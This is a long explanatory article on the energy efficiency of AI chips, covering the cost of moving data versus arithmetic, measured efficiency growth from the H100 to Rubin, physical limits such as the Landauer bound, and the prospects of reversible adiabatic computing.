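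One reason is that on-chip memory has barely shrunk. A memory cell takes up 0.021 square micrometres in both N5 and N3E, and N2 packs memory only about a tenth more densely. Designers who want more memory next to the arithmetic units therefore have to give it a growing share of the chip or stack it on top.

Transistors have also stopped getting cheaper. TSMC does not publish its prices, but press reports put an N2 wafer at around $30,000 and an N3 wafer at around $20,000. N2 fits about 15 percent more transistors into the same area, so at those prices each transistor costs roughly 30 percent more. Moore's law in its original form, as a claim about cost, therefore no longer holds at the leading edge.

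### The energy cost of moving data

Dally's table of energy costs, which his colleague Mark Horowitz compiled for the 45-nanometre process, explains why memory matters so much.

| Operation at 45 nanometres | Energy (picojoules) |
| --- | --- |
| Add two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 0.4 |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory nearby | 5 |
| Read 32 bits from a large memory on the same chip | 50 |
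| Read 32 bits from a separate memory chip | 640 |

A large on-chip memory consists of many small ones, so only 5 of the 50 picojoules used to access it go to reading the data. The other 45 go to sending the address to the right small memory and bringing the data back.

Current chips use less energy for both arithmetic and moving data. Reasonable round figures are 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 picojoules to move one bit across the chip, and 5 picojoules to read one bit from the stacked memory beside the processor. On these figures, an H100 at full speed would use about 150 watts for arithmetic and 136 watts for reading memory, which together are within its 700-watt power limit.

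They also allow an estimate for a typical step in serving a language model. The model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token the chip reads all the weights and uses each one for one multiplication and one addition per user. If the chip serves many users together, each read of the weights serves all of them. But each user also has a separate cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far, which users can't share and the chip has to reread for every new token.

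The table assumes a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, laid out like Meta's Llama 3, and a conversation of 10,000 tokens per user, so each user's cache takes up 3.3 gigabytes. Every bit read also crosses the chip once.

| Users served together | Weights (millijoules per token) | Cache | Arithmetic | Share spent on moving data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6,270 | 147 | 25 | 99.6% |
| 64 | 98 | 147 | 25 | 91% |
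| 256 | 25 | 147 | 25 | 87% |

About nine-tenths of the energy in this step goes to moving data, even with many users. The estimate omits leakage, instruction overhead and the links between chips. Shorter conversations or models that compress their caches would lower the share.

When reading the user's prompt, by contrast, the chip can process thousands of tokens at once. With 10,000 tokens, loading the weights takes less than 1 millijoule per token, while arithmetic takes more than 20. Moving data within the chip still uses substantial energy. In an experimental accelerator that Dally's group built, 47 percent of the energy went into arithmetic and the rest into on-chip memories and wires.

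Moving a bit takes the same energy whatever it represents. Going from 16 bits per value to 4.5 therefore cuts the energy used to move data by a factor of 3.6, and only if developers shrink the cache as well as the weights. Lower precision thus saves less energy than one might expect from the nearly ninefold speed-up of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

Memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) used to double every 4.1 years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3, according to a summary of the older Epoch AI study on ALLPCB. Chipmakers have since put more effort into bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports recent gains of two to three times per GPU generation, though the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved. The H100 reads 3.4 terabytes per second and Rubin reads 22, a gain of 6.5 times, while 16-bit computing speed rose only fourfold.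 But at 5 picojoules per bit, reading 22 terabytes per second would take 880 watts. Bandwidth can't keep growing like this unless the energy per bit falls or buyers accept even hotter chips.

### Growth rates for the same chips

The growth rate depends heavily on what one counts, because efficiency gains come from so many sources. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, treats efficiency as a product of four factors (silicon, number format, model architecture and software systems) and recommends measuring computation against a fixed-precision reference. Otherwise, a change in how computation is defined can hide an efficiency gain.

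The usual estimate is that leading AI chips become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that their energy efficiency at 16-bit precision had doubled about every two years. Meta's MTIA was the most efficient, at 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, one and a half times as efficient as the H100.

Progress since the H100 looks slower when precision stays at 16 bits. The H100s needed to match NVIDIA's 100-megawatt Rubin site would draw 112 megawatts by themselves. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for about 40 percent of the power in an AI data centre, so the whole H100 site would need about 280 megawatts. That makes Rubin 2.8 times as efficient after roughly four years. At that rate, efficiency grows 29 percent a year and doubles every 2.7 years, the same as for computers in general since 2000. If the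 H100 runs at 16 bits and Rubin at 4, the gain is 24-fold, or about 120 percent a year.

To measure how much computing a dollar buys, Epoch AI counts bit-operations, which are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. A chip that runs twice as fast with half as many bits shows no gain by this measure. The average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more bit-operations each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, after which bit-operations per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers shifted to Blackwell chips.

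Some of these gains have nothing to do with technology. The H100's score rose by 25 percent between early 2023 and late 2025 because its price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 while other prices rose. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 times as high as the H100, while NVIDIA's GB300, the later Blackwell system, scores 2.3 times as high. But Epoch AI bases the TPU's price on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the GB300's price includes NVIDIA's large profit margin.

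| Measure | Period | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64-bit FLOP per joule, most efficient supercomputer | 2024–2026 | 0.4% |
| 16-bit FLOP per joule, H100 site to Rubin site | 2022–2026 | 29% |
| 16-bit FLOP per joule, leading AI chips | up to 2024 | 40% |
| Bit-operations per dollar, all chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% |
| FLOP per joule, H100 at 16 bits to Rubin at 4 bits | 2022–2026 | about 120% |

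### Why 64-bit efficiency stalled

The first row of the table comes from the Green500 list, which the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers now publishes. In November 2024 the leader was JEDI, a German machine, with 72.7 billion 64-bit FLOP per joule (TOP500, 2024). In June 2026 it was KAIROS, in Toulouse, with 73.3 billion (TOP500, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the ten most efficient machines kept their positions on the November 2026 list. At the pace from Titan to Frontier, the leading figure would have doubled between November 2024 and November 2026.

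Part of the explanation is who gets the new chips. Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that TOP500 sees no slowdown in technology and blames AI companies' purchases, which have made memory and other components scarce. The top ten machines on the Green500 all use the H100, the closely related GH200 or AMD's MI300A, all released in 2022 or 2023.

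Newer chips would not have helped much, though. The H100 peaks at 67 trillion 64-bit FLOP per second, or 96 billion per joule. The B200, a Blackwell GPU, reaches about 40 trillion on more power, and the B300 only about 1.3 trillion. AMD also chose to reduce 64-bit speed, from 163 trillion FLOP per second on the MI300X to 79 trillion on the later MI355X. Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge, uses more than 4,000 MI355Xs. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) gives Lux's speed as 0.317 exaFLOP per second at 64 bits, 20 at 8 bits and 40 at 4 bits.

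Chipmakers had good reason to do this. A 64-bit multiplier takes up about as much silicon as sixteen 16-bit ones or 256 4-bit ones. AI companies don't need the extra digits, and they buy far more chips than laboratories do.

China's LineShine, the fastest machine on the list, was built with a different priority. It uses only conventional processors and achieves 52 billion 64-bit FLOP per joule, about the same as Frontier in 2022. It is only 3.6 times faster in mixed precision. The Green500 plateau is therefore weak evidence that chips in general have stopped improving, but it does mean that gains in AI chips no longer carry over to other kinds of computing.

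### Counting memory and links

Peak FLOP per second is also a poor guide to how many users a chip can serve, because moving data takes most of the energy and often most of the time. In November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when running AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps.

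A Russian report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes an agent workload in which each request adds about 1,000 new tokens to 262,000 tokens of cached context. The capacity of all AI chips ever sold to serve this workload grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while their peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include the growing number of chips, but together they show that capacity per unit of 8-bit speed rose nearly 1.8-fold.

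Per GPU, the GB300 has eight times the capacity of the H200 on the index. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The GB300 draws about twice the power of the H200, so the gain per joule is roughly fourfold. NVIDIA advertises a much larger gain of up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt. That figure comes from a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis that counts only agents that receive their answers fast enough. This speed requirement is easier for the GB300 to meet because it links 72 GPUs in one rack, while the H200 usually comes in servers of eight. NVIDIA's figure also includes the effect of newer software and 4-bit numbers.

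The index estimates what the hardware could do, without accounting for the quality of the software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

Rubin is now arriving, and NVIDIA (2026) published benchmark results for a 72-GPU Rubin system in November. Epoch AI's index predicts that each Rubin GPU will have about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. The previous generation's gain was much larger, partly because the number of linked GPUs rose from eight to 72, whereas the Rubin system still links 72.

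## How much more efficient can conventional chips become?

Every switch in a CMOS chip turns some energy into heat, and physics sets a minimum for that heat. Published estimates of the headroom, the factor by which efficiency could still rise before reaching a stated limit, range from about 2× to 3,000,000×. They differ so much mainly because they measure different things. The smallest estimates are for a single logic gate, while the largest is based on a bound that would apply to any machine that erases information.

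### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that a computer must give off heat when it loses information. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 without checking. The reset cuts the cell's possible states from two to one. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. For W equally likely states it is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and ln is the natural logarithm. The reset therefore lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2.

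Total entropy cannot fall under the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy. At temperature T, this means they absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.69, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

*A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* (DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, 2016) explains that this figure is the minimum for each bit of information lost, though people often quote it as the minimum for any operation. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Two random inputs contain two bits of information, but the output contains only 0.81 bits because it is 0 three times out of four. The gate therefore loses 1.19 bits and must give off at least 0.82 kT of heat. The paper also describes an artificial synapse whose inputs rarely contain anything new, so it loses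 very little information and its minimum is about 0.0006 kT per step. Reversible operations lose no information, so the limit does not apply to them.

### Why a reliable switch needs more

A transistor holds a bit by keeping electrons behind an energy barrier. Heat keeps the electrons moving at random, and the chance that one gets over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(-E/kT). If the barrier is only kT ln 2 high, that chance is one half, so the stored bit is useless. To keep the chance of an error below 1 in N, the barrier must be at least kT ln N.

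Michael Frank, an engineer who has worked on reversible computing since the 1990s, gave an example in a seminar talk, *Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2004). A processor with a billion gates that each switch ten billion times a second makes about 10^27 switches in three years. For it to make only one error in that time, each energy barrier must be 62 kT high, or 2.6 × 10^-19 joules, which is 90 times the Landauer limit. A circuit that tolerated one error in a thousand switches would need only 7 kT, about ten times the limit. Making errors a million times rarer adds just 14 kT to the barrier.

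Engineers often round the requirement to 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (an attojoule is 10^-18 joules). *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) uses this figure as the minimum for ordinary logic, but notes that neural networks tolerate some errors and could run below it. Today's chips, unlike reversible circuits, lose nearly all of the barrier energy as heat.

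### Adding up transistors and wires

The most detailed public estimate for whole chips is the one by Ho and colleagues. They started from the energy of a reliable switch, counted how many switches a 4-bit operation needs, and added the energy to charge the wires between them:

Energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

They gave every input a range. The last column below shows the geometric mean, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

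| Input | Low | High | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10^-20 | 10^-18 | 1.73 × 10^-19 |
| Transistors switched per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 | 6.32 × 10^-11 |
| Length of each wire (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 | 48.7 |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.245 |

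The energy per switch ranges from about 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit. The low estimate for the number of switches assumes a bare 4-bit multiplier of 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The high estimate adds ten times as much supporting circuitry and assumes that all of it switches. Ho and colleagues took the factor of ten from the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit FLOP it completes per clock cycle. If a third of those transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

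The high end of the capacitance range is today's value, which did not change in the industry's roadmaps between 2007 and 2022. The low end assumes a tenfold reduction, which Ho and colleagues call optimistic. Better insulation between the wires could reduce capacitance by at most a factor of four. Ho and colleagues estimated that each switching transistor in an H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire, five times the spacing between neighbouring gates. They applied the same ratio to future spacings of 2.5 to 38 nanometres.

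Voltage matters most because the formula squares it. In theory, a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but it then carries only about four times as much current when on as when off. Other studies found that some circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 volts, or that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

With the geometric means, the central case is a short calculation:

- Transistors: 1.73 × 10^-19 × 300 = 5.2 × 10^-17 joules
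- Wires: 6.32 × 10^-11 × 48.7 × 10^-9 × 300 × 0.245² = 5.5 × 10^-17 joules
- Total: 1.07 × 10^-16 joules, or 9.3 × 10^15 FLOP per joule

The published result is half of this, 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and averaged the results on a logarithmic scale. This lowers the estimated efficiency because the larger of the transistor and wire energies makes up most of the total. For example, if transistors use ten times their central energy and wires use a tenth of theirs, the total is five times its central value, and it is about the same if the two are swapped.

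The limit is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so a reasonable range is 40 to 1,000 times. At the central estimate, a training run of 10^25 16-bit FLOP would use about 10 megawatt-hours instead of 1.9 gigawatt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $1,000.

### Where the estimate is optimistic

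Much of the improvement depends on wires and voltages that nobody has planned. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Tom's Hardware) reports that imec, a Belgian chip research centre, expects gate spacing to stay at 42 nanometres over several generations, with stacking providing the extra density. Five times that spacing is 210 nanometres, which is above the top of the range for wire length. With that length, today's capacitance, 0.6 volts and 300 wires, the formula gives 2.2 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, about a twentieth of the published estimate. This may be too pessimistic, since stacking can shorten wires without shrinking the gates.

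The formula also leaves out leakage, reasonably, because modern transistors can leak very little. Ho and colleagues calculate that 80 billion transistors of one low-leakage design would lose about a hundredth of a watt, compared with 520 watts for an older kind. But leakage matters more as voltage falls, because circuits run slower and leak for longer during each operation. This is why some circuits use the least energy at around 0.2 volts and use more below that. A model that goes down to 0.1 volts without leakage therefore overestimates efficiency at the lowest voltages, and Ho and colleagues list this as something to improve.

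For running language models, the estimate's biggest omission is memory. Its wire lengths come from inside the arithmetic unit. Reading a 4-bit weight and its share of the scale factor from the memory beside a present chip takes about 22 picojoules, at 5 picojoules per bit. That is roughly 100,000 times the energy of one operation at the estimated limit. Each weight is used in two operations per user, so a chip would have to serve about 50,000 users at once before arithmetic used as much energy as reading the weights. Arithmetic could therefore become 200 times more efficient without saving much of the energy used to run language models, unless memory improved too.

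### A comparison at 4 bits

The H100 has no 4-bit floating-point mode, so Ho and colleagues had to convert their 4-bit limit to 16-bit to compare the two. They assumed that the energy an operation uses rises with the square of its precision in bits, so they divided the limit by 16. This gave 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit FLOP per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. The conversion is equivalent to assuming that an H100 with a 4-bit mode would reach 2.3 × 10^13 4-bit FLOP per joule.

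NVIDIA's Rubin does have a 4-bit mode, so it allows a direct comparison. NVIDIA's datasheet of June 2026 gives 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits and 35 × 10^15 at 4 bits. Going from 16 to 8 bits makes the chip 4.4 times faster, slightly more than the square rule predicts, but going from 8 to 4 only doubles its speed. The total gain is 8.75-fold instead of 16-fold. (NVIDIA also advertises 50 × 10^15 at 4 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity.)

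The estimated headroom also depends on which power figure one uses. NVIDIA uses 1,800 watts per GPU in some of its comparisons, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports a new rating of 2,300 watts.

| Power counted | Watts per GPU | 4-bit FLOP per joule | Headroom to the estimated limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPU, in NVIDIA's comparisons | 1,800 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 240 times |
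| GPU, reported new rating | 2,300 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 310 times |
| Share of a 100-megawatt site | 2,500 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 340 times |
| Share of a rack at its highest setting | 3,150 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 420 times |

Rubin appears to have more room for improvement than the H100, although it is the newer and better chip. This is because the H100's estimated 4-bit efficiency under the square rule is higher than what Rubin achieves four years later. The rule also gives inconsistent results for the H100, whose headroom is 207 times when calculated from its 16-bit speed and about 415 times when calculated from its 8-bit speed. These differences are still smaller than the model's fivefold uncertainty.

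The order of the last two rows is odd, because a GPU's share of a whole site's power should include more than its share of a rack's. NVIDIA's documentation gives a 72-GPU rack a design power of 227 kilowatts. At that level, 40,000 GPUs would need 126 megawatts before cooling. NVIDIA fits them into 100 megawatts by managing power across the site, because it expects that they will not all need maximum power at once. Site figures therefore somewhat overstate Rubin's efficiency gain. At 1,800 watts, the chip alone does only 1.6 times as many 16-bit FLOP per joule as the H100, compared with 2.8 times for the whole site.

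### Ten times per gate

Frank, by then at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, later gave a much lower figure. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) estimated that conventional chips could become only about ten times more efficient. They expected a factor of two from the industry's plans and perhaps another factor of four before thermal noise became a problem. They concluded that the total gain would be between 2 and 12 times, depending on how far voltages can fall. The talk argued for reversible computing, which looks more attractive the closer this limit is, but its reasoning about the limit does not depend on that argument.

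Their figure is for the energy of a logic gate. A gate needs far more than 100 kT because thermal noise acts on its smallest parts. Each transistor has one to four current-carrying channels, and each channel needs its own margin against noise. The wires and other surrounding structures multiply the energy by 30 to 40. Frank and Edwards expected the energy of a typical logic signal to stop falling at about 200 attojoules around 2030. That is almost 50,000 kT, although the individual channels would by then be close to the limit set by thermal noise.

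The factor of two comes from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the successor to the ITRS. *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2022) reported that the roadmap's 2022 edition projected only a doubling of gate-level efficiency by 2037, or less than 5 percent a year. The edition also projected that computing per unit of chip area would rise by up to 14.6 times. Frank and Edwards calculated that this would require about eight times as much power per unit of area, so a 700-watt GPU would become a 5,600-watt GPU of the same size. If power stayed constant instead, a 3.18 GHz processor would have to slow to 0.44 GHz.

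The roadmap's projected doubling over fifteen years may be too cautious. TSMC's move from N3E to N2 cuts power use by 25 to 30 percent, which is an efficiency gain of 1.33 to 1.43 times. If TSMC's measure is comparable to the roadmap's, the industry achieved almost half of the fifteen-year gain, on a logarithmic scale, in about two years. IEEE, the engineering association that publishes the roadmap, also has a newer edition, *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition*, which again covers the next fifteen years.

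A chip's efficiency can improve much more than that of its gates if designers use fewer gates per operation. Frank and Edwards showed this by comparing Frontier with ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997. Frontier did about 41,600 times as many FLOP per joule. They attributed a factor of 200 to better gates and the remaining factor of 208 to better design.

This allows a fairer comparison between their estimate and that of Ho and colleagues. At 1,800 watts, Rubin uses 5.1 × 10^-14 joules per 4-bit FLOP. Charging a 240-nanometre wire of today's kind at 0.7 volts takes 2.4 × 10^-17 joules, so if all of Rubin's energy went into charging such wires, it would charge about 2,200 of them per operation. The central case has only 300, which leaves room for a sevenfold improvement through better design. If gates also improved tenfold, the total improvement would be about 70-fold.

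The two groups also disagree about the hardware. In Ho and colleagues' central case, the energy of one switch and its wire falls to 3.6 × 10^-19 joules, 66 times less than today, while Frank and Edwards allow about a tenfold fall. Most of the difference comes from assuming lower voltage and shorter wires with less capacitance. No one has shown that a large chip can work reliably with such values, so an efficiency gain of 70 times is a more cautious estimate than 240. It is still well within the uncertainty range that Ho and colleagues gave.

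Some published limits don't specify a numerical precision. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the CMOS floor at around 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per operation, and cites Ho and colleagues as one of its sources. Rubin already uses about 450 femtojoules per operation at 16 bits, 100 at 8 bits and 50 at 4 bits, so whether it is above or below this floor depends on the precision. The central estimate by Ho and colleagues comes to about 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits.

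### Six orders of magnitude to the Landauer limit

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives two figures for chips. It is a rough research note from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. Its figure for the current kind of chip, about two orders of magnitude, is the 200-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues, so it does not independently support that estimate.

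Their larger estimate of the possible improvement is about six orders of magnitude. At the Landauer limit, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits. They round this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. That is three million times their figure for current chips, 10^13 FLOP per joule, which is about right for Rubin at 8 bits.

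The arithmetic is correct, but no conventional chip could get close to this bound. Applying the square rule to the limit from Ho and colleagues gives 1.2 × 10^15 8-bit FLOP per joule, about 25,000 times lower than the bound. Most of the gap arises because a reliable switch in their central case uses 60 times the Landauer energy, and an 8-bit operation needs about 1,200 switches instead of 10 erasures. The wires and the method of averaging account for roughly another factor of four. Ordinary multipliers consist of many gates that each discard information, whereas the Forethought figure assumes a machine that discards almost nothing except its inputs. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats limits of this kind as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware.

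The table shows how much power it would take, under each estimate, to do the work that NVIDIA's 100-megawatt Rubin site is rated to do. The two gate-level rows assume chip designs stay the same. The other two cover only arithmetic, not memory or cooling.

| Estimate | What it describes | Headroom | Power for the same work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 roadmap | Gates planned for 2037 | 2 times | 50 megawatts |
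| Frank and Edwards | Gates near the thermal-noise limit | about 10 times | 10 megawatts |
| Ho and colleagues | 4-bit arithmetic on an optimised CMOS chip | 207 times (H100), 240–420 times (Rubin) | 0.3 megawatts |
| Davidson and colleagues | 8-bit arithmetic at the Landauer limit | 3 million times | 23 watts |

For better chips alone to let a desk-sized machine replace a data centre, efficiency gains would therefore have to be close to those in the last row. Even 0.3 megawatts is more than 400 times what an H100 draws.

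### Frank's forecast of 2004

Frank had already said in his 2004 talk that conventional CMOS might have only about a tenfold improvement left. Judging by supercomputers, he seems to have been wrong. He put Blue Gene/L, a leading machine of the time, at about 40 trillion FLOP per second on 200 kilowatts, or 0.2 billion FLOP per joule. Frontier reached 52 billion FLOP per joule in 2022, about 260 times as many.

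But his statement was about the energy of a switch. He expected leakage to stop progress at about 5 attojoules, roughly a tenth of the smallest gate energy of 2004. Frank and Edwards estimate that the smallest gates of 2022 used about 5 attojoules. Gates had therefore improved by about as much as he thought possible, but over 18 years instead of the four to eight he expected. The other factor of 26 in supercomputer efficiency came mostly from better chip and system design.

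Frank had also pointed to that source of improvement. He estimated that a 64-bit FLOP took about 100,000 logic operations in a good arithmetic unit, and that a typical microprocessor added a hundredfold overhead. The gates of 2004 used 0.1 femtojoules per operation, so without that overhead they could have delivered 100 billion FLOP per joule. Frontier had much better gates but delivered about half as much.

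Frank was wrong that leakage would end improvement in gates at 5 attojoules. Manufacturers greatly reduced leakage by adopting transistors whose gates surround the channel on several sides, and in 2023 he again saw room for about a tenfold improvement. In 2004 he had listed such transistors as one way to ease the problem, and had said that the leakage limit was probably not fundamental.

Frank's 2023 limit is harder to avoid, because thermal noise affects any switch that holds a bit behind an energy barrier, whatever its shape. But like his earlier one, it is a limit on gates. Applying it to a whole AI chip means assuming that designers have no more overhead to remove. In 2004, that assumption would have been a much bigger mistake than his error about leakage.

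## Could another kind of non-quantum hardware go past that limit?

Reversible chips might get past the limits on CMOS by recovering most of the switching energy. Analog, optical and several other kinds of chip would multiply with far fewer switches. Engineers have built working examples of nearly all of these chips, but as of late 2026 none appears to have run a large language model using less energy than a GPU does.

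### Charging a circuit slowly

An ordinary logic gate sets a wire to 1 by connecting it directly to a power supply at voltage V. The supply delivers CV² of energy, where C is the capacitance of the wire. Half of this energy is stored on the wire and the other half heats the transistor. When the gate later connects the wire to ground, the stored half becomes heat too. A transistor with less resistance charges the wire faster but wastes just as much energy.

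The waste comes from the large voltage across the transistor while current flows. If the supply instead rises gradually from zero, the wire's voltage follows closely behind and the difference stays small. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, derive the loss for a steady rise that takes time T:

- The current is constant, at CV/T.
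- The heat is current² × R × T, where R is the transistor's resistance.
- Substituting the current gives a loss of CV² × RC/T.

RC is roughly the time the wire would take to charge if the gate connected it directly to the full supply voltage. Ordinary charging loses ½CV², and slow charging cuts that loss by a factor of T/(2RC), as long as the rise time T is much longer than RC. With an RC of 1 picosecond and a rise time of 100 picoseconds, the loss is 50 times smaller. Doubling T halves the loss. When the supply voltage falls, the charge flows back, and a resonant circuit stores the energy for the next cycle. Engineers call this adiabatic charging.

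Adiabatic switching works only if the supply starts at the wire's present voltage. Otherwise, current rushes through as in an ordinary gate. To discharge a wire gently, the circuit needs another signal that still shows whether the wire holds a 1 or a 0. If the circuit has already erased that information, the wire's energy is lost. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for such circuits, notes that erasing a bit in adiabatic logic uses about as much energy as an ordinary switching operation, far more than the Landauer limit.

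This is why the logic has to be reversible: the circuit must keep enough information to work back from its outputs to its inputs. Landauer thought this was useless because the stored information would soon fill the memory, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). His IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a way round this in 1973. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards to return all the other wires to their starting state. This takes about twice as long, though Bennett later showed that a little extra memory can shorten it considerably.

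### The price in speed and chips

A reversible chip that runs at half speed uses half the energy per operation, and so a quarter of the power. Two such chips together do as much work as one at full speed, on half the power. Reversible computing therefore saves energy by using more hardware, which works against shrinking a data centre.

The training run on 10,000 H100s cost $6.5 million in rent, of which about $190,000 was electricity for the chips. Suppose a reversible chip costs as much as an H100 and matches it at full speed, but uses a tenth of the energy per operation when slowed to a tenth of the speed. At that slower speed, the job would need 100,000 chips to finish on time, which would save about $170,000 of electricity but add nearly $60 million of rent.

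Frank answers that conventional chips have a minimum energy per operation, while he sees no clear minimum for the cost of manufacturing a transistor. If transistors keep getting cheaper, a large number of slow ones will eventually cost less overall than conventional chips. Slow chips also stay cool, so manufacturers could stack them closely. But he points out that reducing energy costs helps little once they are far below hardware costs, and gives spacecraft as a case where energy is unusually expensive. By that reasoning, AI data centres would gain little from slow chips at present, except where the grid can't supply more power at any price. The most advanced transistors have also been getting more expensive recently.

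Adiabatic circuits are also bigger. In the design that Łukowski and colleagues simulated, each signal travels together with its opposite, so an inverter takes six transistors instead of two. The power supply also serves as the clock and comes in four versions, each a quarter of a cycle behind the last. A signal that arrives too early must pass through a buffer that only delays it. In their circuit for comparing two 4-bit numbers, 11 of the 22 gates were buffers.

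In simulations, the simplest adiabatic gate used up to 5.2 times less energy than its ordinary equivalent, and the adiabatic comparator up to 2.1 times less. These figures assume that every ordinary gate switches in every cycle, as adiabatic gates of this type do, but many ordinary gates are idle most of the time. If the ordinary gates switched in fewer than about 48 percent of cycles, the comparator's advantage would disappear. The 5.2-fold figure also assumes that both gates run at 1 volt and only 100 megahertz. At that speed, an ordinary gate could run on half the voltage, which would cut its energy use by a factor of four and reduce the adiabatic gate's advantage to about 1.3-fold.

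This objection is old. In *Prospects for Computing Beyond CMOS*, Theis, then director of physical sciences at IBM Research, recalled that careful studies in the mid-1990s had found no advantage in adiabatic circuits made of CMOS transistors over conventional low-power ones.

The simulated gains also assume a perfect power supply. Łukowski and colleagues designed a realistic one that draws 835 microwatts at 3 gigahertz and can drive about 1,000 gates, which works out to about 0.27 femtojoules per gate per cycle. The simplest gate uses about 0.1 femtojoules at its best operating point, so the supply would waste more energy than the gates.

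### Measured energy recovery

Frank and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the first reversible processor chips between 1996 and 1999. The logic worked, but Quanta Magazine reports that the chips could not yet save energy in practice. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) lists about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips performed as expected, but none led to anything large enough to sell.

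DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle was the inductor, the coil that stores the recovered energy. A reversible chip takes in about as much power as the ordinary chip it replaces and gives most of it back. The supply for a reversible version of a 1,000-watt GPU would have to push nearly 1,000 watts in and out about a billion times a second. A coil with a quality factor of 20, the value Łukowski and colleagues assumed, loses about 31 percent of its stored energy per cycle. DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors instead, which would need cooling. He calculates that one layer of them could power a small control chip, but a chip like NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

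Vaire, a London start-up where Frank now works, is the company that has got furthest. In *Industry perspective*, Frank and Edwards (2025) conclude from the limits on conventional gates that adiabatic reversible CMOS offers a way to keep improving, and they present this as Vaire's view. Vaire has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though Frank had been making the same argument for two decades before he joined.

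Vaire tested its first chip, Ice River, in August 2025. The chip contains both simple reversible logic and a resonant power supply. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that a conventional driver used 1.41 times as much energy as Vaire's to run an adder, and 1.77 times as much to charge a bank of capacitors. The adder result is a saving of 29 percent, which matches the Science News figure.

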